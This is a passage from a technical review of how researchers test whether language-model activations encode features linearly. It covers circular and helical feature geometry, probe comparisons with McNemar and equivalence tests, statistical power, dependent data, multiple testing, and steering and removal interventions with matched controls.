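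They checked the procedure on artificial activations with known components. When there was no interaction, the intended false-positive rate was 5 per cent. The actual rate was 6.2 per cent with 10 observations per word and class, 5.9 per cent with 24 and 4.9 per cent with 100. It ranged from 3 to 10 per cent depending on the number of coordinates, but stayed at 6 per cent even when the variance between contexts was 50 times the variance between words and classes. With 24 observations and at least 768 coordinates, the procedure detected every interaction that made up 3 per cent or more of the structure.

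The next experiment trained small networks on artificial languages, in some of which word and class contributed purely additively to the next word. Even on those languages, networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, developed a detectable interaction in 45 per cent of runs. A single unit can produce an interaction. If it applies ReLU to the sum of two inputs that are each −1 or 1, its output is 2 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 2. But the interactions in the trained networks were small, with a median share of 0.6 per cent at the largest width. A sensitive test will therefore reject exact additivity in networks that are additive for most purposes.

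In six language models, the interaction was larger. Its share of the differences between word-and-class averages was below 1 per cent at the input and rose with depth. At the deepest layer, the ranges across models were:

| Component | Noun or verb (per cent) | Subject or object (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66 to 85 | 83 to 90 |
| Class | 4 to 8 | 5 to 10 |
| Interaction | 10 to 24 | 5 to 9 |

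For nouns and verbs, the interaction is larger than the class effect. If the class effect is 5 per cent and the interaction 15, a typical word's change from noun to verb has a cosine of about 0.5 with the average change. That cosine is far above chance in a space with hundreds of coordinates, but the shared direction accounts for only a quarter of the change's squared length. Houghton and colleagues also removed the shared direction and then, for each word, trained probes to tell its noun uses from its verb uses. Accuracy was still 90 and 94 per cent for the largest models in the two families, compared with about 50 per cent for shuffled labels.

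This is good evidence against a single "verb" vector that works for every word. It is weaker evidence against linear encoding in general, because words often change their meaning along with their class. The verb "book", for example, usually means to reserve something. Even an additive code with features for both meaning and class would produce an interaction in a table that records only word and class.

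### Two indices for two-dimensional features

Some features vary in more than one dimension, which raises the question of whether they are single features or several simple ones. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if, after some rotation, its coordinates split into two parts a and b in either of two ways:

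- Separable: a and b are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- Mixture: the feature consists of separate cases, in one of which b is constant. Breeds of dog might be an example, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. For a two-dimensional feature f, they try 1,000 angles, sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each one and compute the mutual information from the counts. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band:

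max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²] ), with ε = 0.1.

An irreducible feature should have a high separability index, even though the name suggests the opposite, and a low mixture index. A circle meets both criteria. However it is rotated, knowing one coordinate of a point leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the separability index is high. The mixture index is low because no narrow band contains most of the points.

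Neither index has a null distribution, and the first is biased in small samples. If 2,000 points are drawn uniformly at random from a square, the true mutual information is zero, but the grid estimate would average nearly 0.2 bits. Features that are active on fewer inputs therefore tend to look less separable. Shuffling one coordinate against the other and repeating the calculation would show how much of the index is due to this bias.

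### The days of the week

Engels and colleagues grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and looked for circles. In three clusters, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay around a circle in the right order. When they ranked all the clusters by a score combining the two indices, these three came 9th, 15th and 28th. With a different way of combining the indices, the months fell to 105th. The indices can help narrow a search, but many clusters that the researchers had no interpretation for scored higher.

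A fitted circle would be weak evidence by itself. The averages for seven days generally span six dimensions, so a linear map can place the days around a circle in any order. Engels and colleagues fitted circles to five principal components. If those covered five of the six dimensions, days in random order would still give an average R² of 5/6.

The order of the days is better evidence, provided the plane was chosen without using that order. Seven points can go around a circle in 360 orders, treating rotations and reflections as the same, so a random arrangement has a probability of about 0.003 of being right. With four planes, the probability that at least one has the right order is at most 0.011. The twelve months have almost 20 million possible orders, so chance is not a plausible explanation for finding them in the right one.

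The circle also predicts where times between the days fall. In Mistral 7B, "very late on Monday" was closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" was, which there would be no reason to expect if the seven days were represented by unrelated directions.

The intervention experiments used questions such as "Which day is two days from Monday?" Mistral answered 31 of the 49 questions correctly. Engels and colleagues moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle, replaced everything else in that activation with its average, and measured the effect on the answer. In early layers, this worked almost as well as inserting the other day's entire activation. When they moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so having a circle does not mean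 a model can calculate with it.

### A spiral for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, regressed the activations for each number a from 0 to 99 on a itself and on cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The linear term gives a straight line and each cosine and sine pair gives a circle, so together they form a generalised helix.

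The helix has little freedom to fit noise. The sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number, so only eight functions remain, while the averages for 100 numbers can span 99 dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order would therefore explain only about 8 per cent of the variation among the averages.

To test whether the fit captures what the model uses, they ran GPT-J on an addition problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with a fitted one for the right number. The effect on the correct answer, measured on the model's internal score for it, was:

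| Replacement | Addition | Dividing by 5, rounded down | Multiplying by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 8.34 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 4.25 | 4.85 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix did better than the principal components, and a helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no relevant effect. The comparison with the polynomial is less informative because a ninth-degree polynomial can change direction at most eight times, while a wave with period 10 does so about 20 times between 0 and 99. On the other two tasks, the principal components did better than the helix, so the activations contain structure that the helix does not capture.

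The helix formula is linear in its eight functions. One can read the wave with period 2 as a feature for whether a number is odd or even, and the waves with periods 5 and 10 as features of its last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark still consider the helix to be evidence against the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis, because the model does not represent a number as a whole along one direction.

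### A code based on magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, to repeat up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30. They then tried to replace one symbol in the network's memory by changing its activation. The linear methods assumed that each position, or each pair of neighbouring positions, has its own subspace. The third method assumed that a symbol has the same vector at every position but a different scale. The percentage of correct outputs after each kind of edit was:

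| Coordinates in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Scale for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The smallest networks therefore seem to store positions as magnitudes. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network reads the symbol with the largest scale first, subtracts it and then reads the next. The method also works on large networks that have separate subspaces, so its success points to an onion representation only when the linear methods fail.

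An example with one coordinate shows why linear probes have trouble. Let two symbols x₁ and x₂ each be −1 or 1, and let the network store u = x₁ + x₂/2, which can be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. The sign of u gives x₁, but x₂ alternates between −1 and 1 as u rises, so no single cut-off can recover it. For the networks with 64 coordinates, an MLP probe that had to decode the whole sequence at once also failed. Only probes that removed the symbols one by one succeeded. A comparison of linear and MLP probes would therefore have failed to detect the code.

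In the example, u is exactly additive in x₁ and x₂, although Csordás and colleagues present the result as a counterexample to the claim that networks encode everything linearly, and Lee and colleagues list it as one. The edits that worked on the real networks add a vector that depends on the old symbol, the new symbol and the position, but not on the other symbols, as additivity predicts. The small networks lack a separate direction for each position. The result refutes linear decoding and nearly orthogonal feature directions for these networks, but it supports additive encoding.

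### Searching for curves

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) estimates a feature's shape from the data, whereas a researcher testing for a circle or a helix has to guess the shape first. For a feature z, such as a year, the method looks for the function f(z) that a linear probe predicts best, then for the best-predicted function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. These functions trace a manifold, which here means a smooth curve or surface in activation space.

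This can serve as a specification test. If the average activation changes linearly with z, any function of z that is uncorrelated with z is also uncorrelated with every coordinate, so no linear probe can predict it. More generally, if the average activation stays within d dimensions, the R² values of uncorrelated functions of z sum to at most d.

Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B, using the titles and creators of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. After a rotation that made the functions easier to interpret, five of them separated the decades. Their R² values on held-out works were between 0.34 and 0.44 and added up to 1.97. The sum could not exceed 1 if the average activation followed a straight line as the year changed, so it must follow a curve. For 17,381 places in the United States, the method found a function of location that the activations predict better than they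 predict latitude or longitude.

The conclusion that the model has a curved code for time depends on Modell's stated assumption that the feature is independent of everything else in the activation. This is doubtful for release dates, because the prompts name the artist and most artists are active in only a few decades. A separate direction for each artist or genre could therefore produce the same functions. A probe can also learn an artist's decade from the training half of the data, unless all of that artist's works are in the same half. Adding the vectors for a target year to the model's activations in the early and middle layers made that year a more likely answer, but adding vectors for the typical artists of a decade might do the same.

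A theory that predicts the shape in advance allows a stricter test. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. In a table of these frequencies, each row is the previous one shifted by one place, and the main patterns of any such table are waves. Word vectors built from the slowest wave place the months on a circle. They prove this for word-embedding models and find that the predictions match large language models. The shape survived even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. The circle may therefore reflect the statistics of text rather than any calculation with months.

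Other work tests different properties of manifolds. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, argue that the cosine similarity of two activations may reflect the shortest path between them along the manifold, and they check the theory's predictions on text embeddings and language models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a statistical test that rejected the hypothesis that the input vectors for the whole vocabulary lie on a manifold. The months could still lie on a circle, since they are only twelve of those words.

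### One direction or a small subspace

Researchers disagree about whether a curve contradicts linear encoding. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) places manifolds outside the linear representation hypothesis, while Modell considers them compatible with it. Engels and colleagues accept both descriptions. Olah distinguishes one-dimensionality from mathematical linearity, and the circle of weekdays counts against only the first. It therefore refutes the strong hypothesis only if defenders of that hypothesis mean that features are one-dimensional.

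The weaker claim that a feature occupies a linear subspace rules out almost nothing unless the subspace's dimension is limited. For example, the averages for the seven days of the week always fit in six dimensions.

The subspace reading becomes testable if it includes additivity. Modell defines superposition as a sum in which each concept contributes its own curve, regardless of the values of the others. The circle of weekdays should then keep its size and orientation when the rest of the sentence changes. A researcher could compute the seven weekday averages separately for sentences about the past and the future, and estimate the interaction from split halves as Houghton and colleagues do. The code is additive if the circle only shifts between the two sets of sentences, but not if it shrinks or rotates.

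The autoencoder clusters may already show such an interaction. Their first principal component was usually an "intensity" that set the radius of the circle, so Engels and colleagues describe the overall shape as a cone. On a cone, intensity multiplies the day's position instead of adding to it, so a table of intensity against day would fail Tukey's test. But Elhage and colleagues' definition of a linear representation also multiplies each feature's direction by its strength. The cone fits that definition if each day counts as a feature with its own direction and intensity counts as its strength.

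## Power, sample size and evidence for approximate linearity

A study that finds no curve, interaction or gap between probes may have been unable to detect one. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a preregistered test of whether a probe could use a language model's activations to read the state belonging to an option the model did not choose. The probe scored close to chance on 293 pairs of examples, which met the study's criteria for sample size. The result could still mean either that the activations did not make the information accessible or that they did and the probe could not read it.

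Large samples cause the opposite problem, because with enough data a test of exact linearity will almost always reject. Trained networks are unlikely to be exactly linear anywhere, and Houghton and colleagues found small interactions even in networks trained on purely additive languages. The result of the test therefore depends as much on the sample size as on the network. Suppose a researcher adds one term, such as a square, to a linear regression, and the curve it captures has a variance equal to a fraction f of the noise variance. A test of that term at the 5 per cent level has 80 per cent power with about 7.85/f examples. At that power, detecting a curve with 1 per cent of the noise variance takes about 785 examples, and detecting one with 0.001 per cent takes about 785,000.

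### The sample size for a probe comparison

When two probes classify the same test items, only the items that exactly one of them gets right show which probe is more accurate. Quinn McNemar's test of 1947 uses just these items. If the MLP alone is right on b items and the linear probe alone on c, the test statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c).

If the probes are equally accurate, this statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5 per cent of samples. In the earlier example with 2,000 inputs, b was 100 and c was 60, so the statistic is 40²/160 = 10 and the p-value is about 0.002.

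Suppose a researcher wants to detect a gap of 2 percentage points between probes that disagree in correctness on 10 per cent of items. The MLP alone is then right on 6 per cent and the linear probe alone on 4 per cent. For 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level, the number of test items is

n = (1.96·√0.10 + 0.84·√(0.10 − 0.02²))²/0.02² ≈ 1,960.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The required number of items is proportional to the disagreement rate and inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a gap of half a point would take about 31,400 items. Detecting the 0.1-point gain that a hidden layer gave Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech probe would take about 78,000 words, even if the two probes disagreed on only 1 per cent of them.

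Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, simulate the same case. They assume a true gap and a disagreement rate, draw many artificial test sets of size n, run McNemar's test on each and count how often it finds a significant gap in the right direction. This power was about 25 per cent with 500 items and nearly 80 per cent with 2,000. With 500 items, the significant gaps were on average 1.9 times the true gap, because only an unusually large observed gap can be significant in a small sample. Small studies that reject linearity therefore tend to exaggerate the nonlinearity.

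The assumed gap should come from earlier studies, validation data or a range of plausible values. Card and colleagues advise against computing power from the observed gap after the experiment. A gap with a p-value of exactly 0.05 gives a power of about 50 per cent at any sample size, so the calculation adds nothing to the p-value.

The formula also treats the two trained probes as fixed, although a probe trained on little data may miss a signal that a better one would find. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) measured this effect for probes that predict which demographic group a sentence mentions. They varied the share of sentences that mention any group and calculated the smallest share that an ideal probe could detect. In simulations, probes that had to learn from the data needed shares 2 to 2.5 times as large. The required sample grows with the inverse square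 of the share, so these probes would need four to six times as much data to detect the same share as an ideal probe. Hai and Li recommend reporting null results below the detection limit as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

### Recommendations from a pilot study

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose a way to choose the size of a probing dataset:

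1. Run both probing set-ups on a small pilot dataset and record the gap in accuracy.
2. Halve the gap.
3. Find the number of training examples for which a bound from learning theory keeps each probe's accuracy within that distance of the best its kind could achieve.
4. Add validation and test sets in fixed proportion to the training set.

They then check the recommended size with McNemar's test and the simulation method of Card and colleagues.

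The bound in the third step is √(2·ln(2F/δ)/n), where n is the number of training examples, F the number of possible probes and δ the chance that the bound fails, which they set to 10⁻⁸. For a probe with D coordinates and a constant, each stored as a 32-bit number, they put F at 2³²·(D + 1). F should instead be 2³² raised to the power D + 1, because every combination of weights is a different probe. With 768 coordinates and a pilot gap of 10 points, their count requires about 38,000 training examples and the correct one about 14 million. Their recommendations are therefore rules of thumb without the guarantee the theory was meant to provide.

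In practice, the recommended sample sizes were larger than necessary and unstable. In one experiment, which compared BERT and GloVe word vectors for predicting the tense of a sentence, 16,384 training examples and 4,096 test examples gave enough power. The recommended number of training examples ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million, because the formula divides by the square of the pilot gap, which varied from 0.9 to 4.9 points.

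Another experiment compared how well a linear probe and an MLP detect whether two words in a sentence have changed places. The average gap was between 0.7 and 2.2 points, and 16,384 test items did not give enough power to detect it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this comparison "collapses", meaning that the two probes are effectively the same and that more data would not help. A failure to reject does not support that conclusion. The average gap on the largest dataset was 1.3 points, which McNemar's test should usually detect with so many items unless the probes disagree on more than a third of them. The gap may instead have varied a lot between training runs. An interval across runs would have shown how large a gap was still possible.

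### The limits of omnibus tests

An omnibus test does not free the researcher from deciding which departures matter. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved a limit on the power of any test. Take a set of orthogonal directions in which the truth could depart from the null hypothesis, each time by the same distance K, measured in standard errors. For a test with level α,

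Σ (power − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)·(exp(K²) − 1),

where the sum runs over the directions. Janssen's subject is whether a sample comes from a given distribution, but linear regression with normal noise of known variance has the same mathematical form.

At the 5 per cent level, a one-sided test of the correct direction has 80 per cent power when K is about 2.49, which makes the right side of the inequality about 23. Each direction in which a test has 50 per cent power contributes 0.45², or about 0.2, so no test can have 50 per cent power in more than 113 directions. A layer with 4,096 coordinates has 4,096 squared terms, before counting products. A test with equal power against all the squared terms would have at most 12.5 per cent power against each.

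Escanciano (2009), in *On the Lack of Power of Omnibus Specification Tests*, showed that omnibus tests of regression models have substantial power against small departures only within a finite-dimensional space, and the researcher usually does not know which space that is. With enough data, an omnibus test will still detect any fixed departure, but it may need far more data than a study has.

The cost is already large with 200 directions. Suppose there are 2,000 examples, 200 independent normal components and noise of known variance, and the true relation contains the square of one component. The approximate power of two tests at the 5 per cent level is:

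| Variance of the curve (per cent of noise variance) | Test of that square alone (per cent) | Joint test of all 200 squares (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 52 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 81 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 98 | 20 |

A study that does not reject linearity should report the type and size of a nonlinearity it could have detected. Researchers can make some tests more sensitive to particular departures. Jiang and Tsyawo designed their omnibus test so that researchers can raise its power against departures they choose, and *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models* describes a version of its test that checks several candidate departures and uses the largest statistic.

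### Adding a nonlinearity of known size

Real activations do not have independent normal components, so a researcher has to find the power of a test by simulation:

1. Collect activations from the layer of interest on inputs unrelated to the feature. Keep the sample size of the real study and its grouping into documents or templates.
2. Invent a feature and encode it linearly, at a strength that gives the linear probe about the same score as on the real feature.
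3. Add a nonlinear part of a chosen size.
4. Run the entire test, including any tuning, and record whether it rejects linearity.
5. Repeat this several hundred times for each of several sizes, including zero, and plot the rejection rate against the size.

When the departure from linearity is zero, the rejection rate should be close to the significance level. With 500 repetitions and a true rate of 5 per cent, the estimated rate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The departure size at which the rejection rate reaches 80 per cent is the smallest that the study could reliably have detected for that shape of departure.

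The nonlinear part can take several forms:

- Circle: place the feature's values along an arc in a plane. The size is the angle that the arc covers, from almost straight to a full circle.
- Quadratic term: add a multiple of the square of one activation component to the label, after removing whatever the coordinates predict linearly. The size is its share of the noise variance.
- Interaction: encode two invented features along their own directions and add a multiple of their product along a third. The size is that multiple.

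The added structure must be of a kind the test can detect. If values are spread evenly along an arc and there is no noise, a linear probe for position along the arc explains 98.6 per cent of the variance on a half circle and 61 per cent on a full one. Comparing probes would therefore show almost no difference on the half circle, while a reverse regression of activations on the feature would easily detect the bend. Likewise, an interaction between two features that lies along its own direction leaves both features linearly decodable, so only a test of additivity can detect it.

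Hai and Li found another case of curvature that comparing linear and nonlinear probes would not detect. They placed two groups of points on spheres of known curvature. As the curvature increased, the straight-line distance between the groups shrank and the linear probe became less accurate. But with noise in every direction, MLPs and other nonlinear probes recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. A small gap between linear and nonlinear probes would therefore not be evidence that the points lay on a flat surface.

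### Equivalence tests

To support approximate linearity, a researcher can reverse the usual hypotheses. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the nonlinear probe outperforms the linear probe by at least a stated margin. The researcher rejects it, and claims approximate linearity, only if the upper 95 per cent confidence bound for the performance gap is below the margin. If the true gap is at least the margin, the researcher will make this claim at most 5 per cent of the time. Under this test, a small or noisy dataset makes approximate linearity harder to support.

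For two probes tested on the same n items, the standard error of the gap g is √((p − g²)/n), where p is the share of items on which exactly one probe is right. The upper bound is the observed gap plus 1.645 standard errors. Suppose three studies all observe a gap of 0.5 points and a disagreement rate of 10 per cent:

| Test items | McNemar p-value | Upper bound on the gap (points) | Supports linearity within 1 point |
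|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75 | 3.1 | no |
| 4,000 | 0.32 | 1.3 | no |
| 100,000 | 0.0000006 | 0.7 | yes |

The largest study rejects exact linearity, yet it is the only one that supports approximate linearity.

The required sample size is calculated as before. If the probes are equally accurate and disagree on 10 per cent of items, a test with a margin of 1 point needs about 6,200 items for 80 per cent power. If the true gap in accuracy is half a point, the same test needs about 24,700.

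Statisticians have built similar tests for regression. *Validation of Linear Regression Models* (Dette and Munk, 1998) tests the null hypothesis that the true relation lies at least a chosen distance from the linear model, so rejecting it is evidence that the relation is approximately linear. The distance is the average squared difference between the true relation and the closest linear one, which is L_lin − L_best in the probe comparison. Dette and Munk estimate it without fitting a flexible regression, so the result does not depend on how well an MLP is trained. *The limit distribution of weighted L2-goodness-of-fit statistics* (Baringhaus, Ebner and Henze, 2017) derives power approximations, confidence intervals and an equivalence test for statistics that measure how far a distribution is from a null model.

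The margin can also apply to explained variance. *Can we disregard the whole model?* (Campbell and Lakens, 2019) tests the null hypothesis that a regression's R² is at least as large as a chosen margin. This test treats the predictors as fixed, while *A non-inferiority test for R-squared with random regressors* (2020) covers predictors that come from a random sample, as activations usually do. For linearity, the relevant quantity is the variance explained by the added nonlinear terms. The earlier RESET test on 20,000 examples rejected linearity although the square and cube of the fitted value removed only 0.1 per cent of the residual variance. The upper confidence bound for their true contribution is about 0.2 per cent, so the same data would support approximate linearity with a margin of 1 per cent, though only against curves that those two terms can capture.

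An overfitted MLP can miss a real nonlinearity, which makes the equivalence test too easy to pass. The researcher should therefore show that the same MLP, trained in the same way, detects a simulated nonlinearity as large as the equivalence margin.

### Choosing the margin

Researchers often judge the gap without stating a margin, or use one they do not justify. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) counts a signal as not fully linear if a deeper classifier "substantially improves AUROC", but this rule cannot be tested without a number for "substantially". Agarwal uses a threshold of 0.03 to exclude concepts from the PoolBench ranking but 0.02 in a chart of which concepts pass, so film-review sentiment on Mistral, with a gap of 0.027, passes at the first threshold but fails at the second. *A non-inferiority test for R-squared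 with random regressors* advises researchers to fix the margin before they see any data, since otherwise they can choose one that the result meets.

The best justification for a margin comes from how people will use the probe. If a monitor checks a million messages a day, one point of accuracy means 10,000 more errors, and the operator can decide whether avoiding them is worth a more complex probe. Without such an application, the margin could be a fraction of the linear probe's lead over its baseline. If the linear probe is 90 per cent accurate and the baseline 60 per cent, a twentieth of the lead is 1.5 points. This also prevents a common mistake, which is to treat a small gap between the two probes as evidence of linearity when neither can detect the concept. The linear probe then has almost no lead, so the margin is close to zero too.

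A fixed margin in percentage points can be meaningless when the linear probe's accuracy is close to 100 per cent. If the linear probe is right on 98.5 per cent of items, no other probe can beat it by 2 points, so a 2-point margin guarantees a finding of approximate linearity. A margin on the share of the linear probe's errors that the MLP corrects would avoid this. Variation between training runs is a poor basis for a margin, because careless training would increase the variation and so widen the margin.

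The margin must also apply to the right quantity. The tolerance ε in the definition by Lee and colleagues limits the linear probe's total error, while an equivalence margin limits how much of that error a nonlinear probe could remove. A linear probe for a very noisy feature can have a large error even though no other probe does better, so it fails the first standard and passes the second. Neither standard covers steering. In the earlier example of y = u², the linear probe would satisfy a margin of 10 per cent of the variance, but the same change in u changes y much more at one end of the range than at the other. Someone who wants to edit the feature needs a margin for how much that effect varies.

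### Dependent data

The sample sizes above assume independent items. Tokens from one document share a topic and an author, so a probe that fails on one is more likely to fail on the others. If each document supplies m tokens, and the advantage of one probe over the other has correlation ρ between two tokens from the same document, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)·ρ.

With 100 tokens per document and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 5.95, which raises the 1,960 items to about 11,700. Adding more tokens from the same documents helps very little. Twenty documents with this correlation never provide more information than 400 independent tokens, however long the documents are.

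The remedy is to treat the document as the unit of analysis. For a confidence interval, the researcher resamples whole documents. For a p-value, they add up the MLP's advantage within each document, repeatedly reverse the signs of these totals at random, and compare the original sum across documents with the sums after each reversal.

Templates create the same problem. Hai and Li built their sentences from 340 contexts, such as a profession in a particular sentence frame, and kept each context within one cross-validation fold. Matched sentences, such as those that differ only in "man" and "woman", also stayed in the same fold.

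Repeating an analysis with new random splits does not create new data either. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise to measure its false alarm rate at a nominal level of 5 per cent. When they treated five random splits of one dataset as independent, the rate was 22 to 32 per cent. Averaging the five results and using the standard error for a single sample lowered the rate to 7 to 11 per cent, which was still above 5 per cent because probes from different folds share training data. Multiplying the standard error by 1.4 lowered it to 2 to 4 per cent, but with duplicate sentences in the dataset, the corrected rate rose to 12 per cent.

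Adding test items does not show how a result would vary between networks. This does not matter if the claim is about one particular model, as in Lee and colleagues' definition. A claim about an architecture or a training method needs several networks trained from different random seeds, with each network as one observation. With five networks, the smallest p-value a one-sided sign test can give is 1/32, or about 0.03, when the MLP performs better in all five. Models from the same family are also not fully independent. Four of Hai and Li's six models are sizes of GPT-2, so agreement among the six is weaker evidence than agreement among six unrelated models would be.

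### Multiple layers and features

Testing many layers and features produces false alarms even when every test is valid. With 24 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 71 per cent. In Hai and Li's noise experiments, families of 24 tests without the corrected standard error produced at least one false alarm in 83 to 95 per cent of cases. Using the corrected standard error and dividing the significance level by 24 (the Bonferroni correction) reduced that rate to 3 per cent or less in the settings with 1,000 simulations.

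The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, while the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the rejections. Benjamini–Hochberg sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05·k/m, and rejects the first k hypotheses. It suits a search over many features in which a few mistakes are acceptable. In one set of 216 tests, Hai and Li had 162 detections before correction, 159 after Benjamini–Hochberg and 109 after Bonferroni. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so for them the earlier comparison of the largest real and null scores usually has more power than Bonferroni.

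A specification test is less likely to reject linearity at a stricter significance level. If a study tests 32 layers with a Bonferroni correction, the worked example needs about 4,000 items per layer, instead of 1,960, to keep its 80 per cent power. A researcher who applies the correction without collecting more data will find fewer departures from linearity, but this does not support the linear claim.

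Whether equivalence tests need a multiple-testing correction depends on the claim. A researcher who claims that a feature is approximately linear in all 32 layers needs every upper bound to fall below the margin. Each test can use the 5 per cent level without correction, because the claim is false only if at least one layer exceeds the margin, and that layer passes at most 5 per cent of the time. A researcher who tests 32 layers and reports whichever ones pass needs a correction, because each layer is another chance to make a false claim.

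## Interventions as tests of whether a linear code is used

A probe can recover a feature that the network does not need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe with one hidden layer still predicted tense from the activations of one such network with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network trained on an equally large sample of ordinary sentence pairs.

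Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. On the full data, probe accuracy for the same kind of network was 82.5 per cent with pretrained vectors and 61.4 per cent with random ones (chance is 50 per cent).

To test for use, researchers change the activation and observe the output. There are three common ways to do this:

| Intervention | Null hypothesis | Matched control |
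|---|---|---|
| Add a direction | The output moves no more than after another push of the same size | Random directions, or directions computed from shuffled labels |
| Remove a subspace | The output suffers no more than after another loss of the same size | Random subspaces |
| Swap a component | The output follows the swapped value no more often than the same search would achieve without the variable | The same search on a random network |

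### Adding a direction

Steering adds a vector to the activation, often the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts. A large enough vector in any direction disturbs a network, so a change in the output is evidence that the network uses the chosen direction only if control vectors change the output less.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors with three controls: random directions of the same length, vectors computed after shuffling the prompts' labels, and directions chosen to disturb the output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did. The steering vectors moved the behaviour score by 0.124 on average (95 per cent interval 0.105 to 0.144), while all three controls had effects near zero.

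Random directions of the same length control only for the size of the change to the activations. In a space with thousands of coordinates, a random direction is nearly orthogonal to any direction the network uses, so adding it barely changes the activation along that direction. Activations also vary far more in some directions than in others, and a difference between averages tends to lie in the directions of large variation regardless of what the labels mean. Vectors computed from shuffled labels share this tendency, so they are a stricter control if they have the same length as the real vector.

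Random directions can still affect a model's outputs. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the share of outputs in the category "social" by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths. The probe's direction moved that share by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one. The paper acknowledges that a single random direction cannot show how much such effects vary from one direction to another.

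A vector that has a larger effect than its controls may still act on something other than the intended concept. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured steering effects against five random vectors, then swapped the meanings of the answer labels. The average standardised effect fell from 4.94 to zero. The effect would have stayed the same if the vectors had moved only the concept and reversed if they had moved only the label, so they probably affected both. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that steering meant to repair a model's reasoning often just biased the model towards one label.

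Failure to steer a model with a linear code is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the code. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a readable representation in the language model Gemma that gave no control over behaviour, but the intervention covered only the last token at layer 18. The paper proposes trying other layers and positions. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours between how clearly the two sets of activations separate and how well steering works.

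Successful steering does not identify a unique direction either. If later layers use only the first of two coordinates, adding (1, 0) has exactly the same effect as adding (1, 5), although the vectors are 79 degrees apart. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove more generally that when the output is insensitive to a direction, adding that direction to a steering vector gives another vector that steers equally well for small pushes.

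Their experiments are less convincing than the proof. They added random vectors of length 1 to steering vectors and found little difference in the output, but this is a weak test if the steering vectors are much longer than that. They also found that two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had similar effects. This would also happen if neither vector changed sentiment much.

### Removing a direction or subspace

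Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed features from BERT's activations and measured how well it could still predict words. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier for the feature, removes the directions it uses, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the main experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94 per cent:

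| Feature | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (per cent) | Word accuracy without the feature (per cent) | Word accuracy without random directions (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
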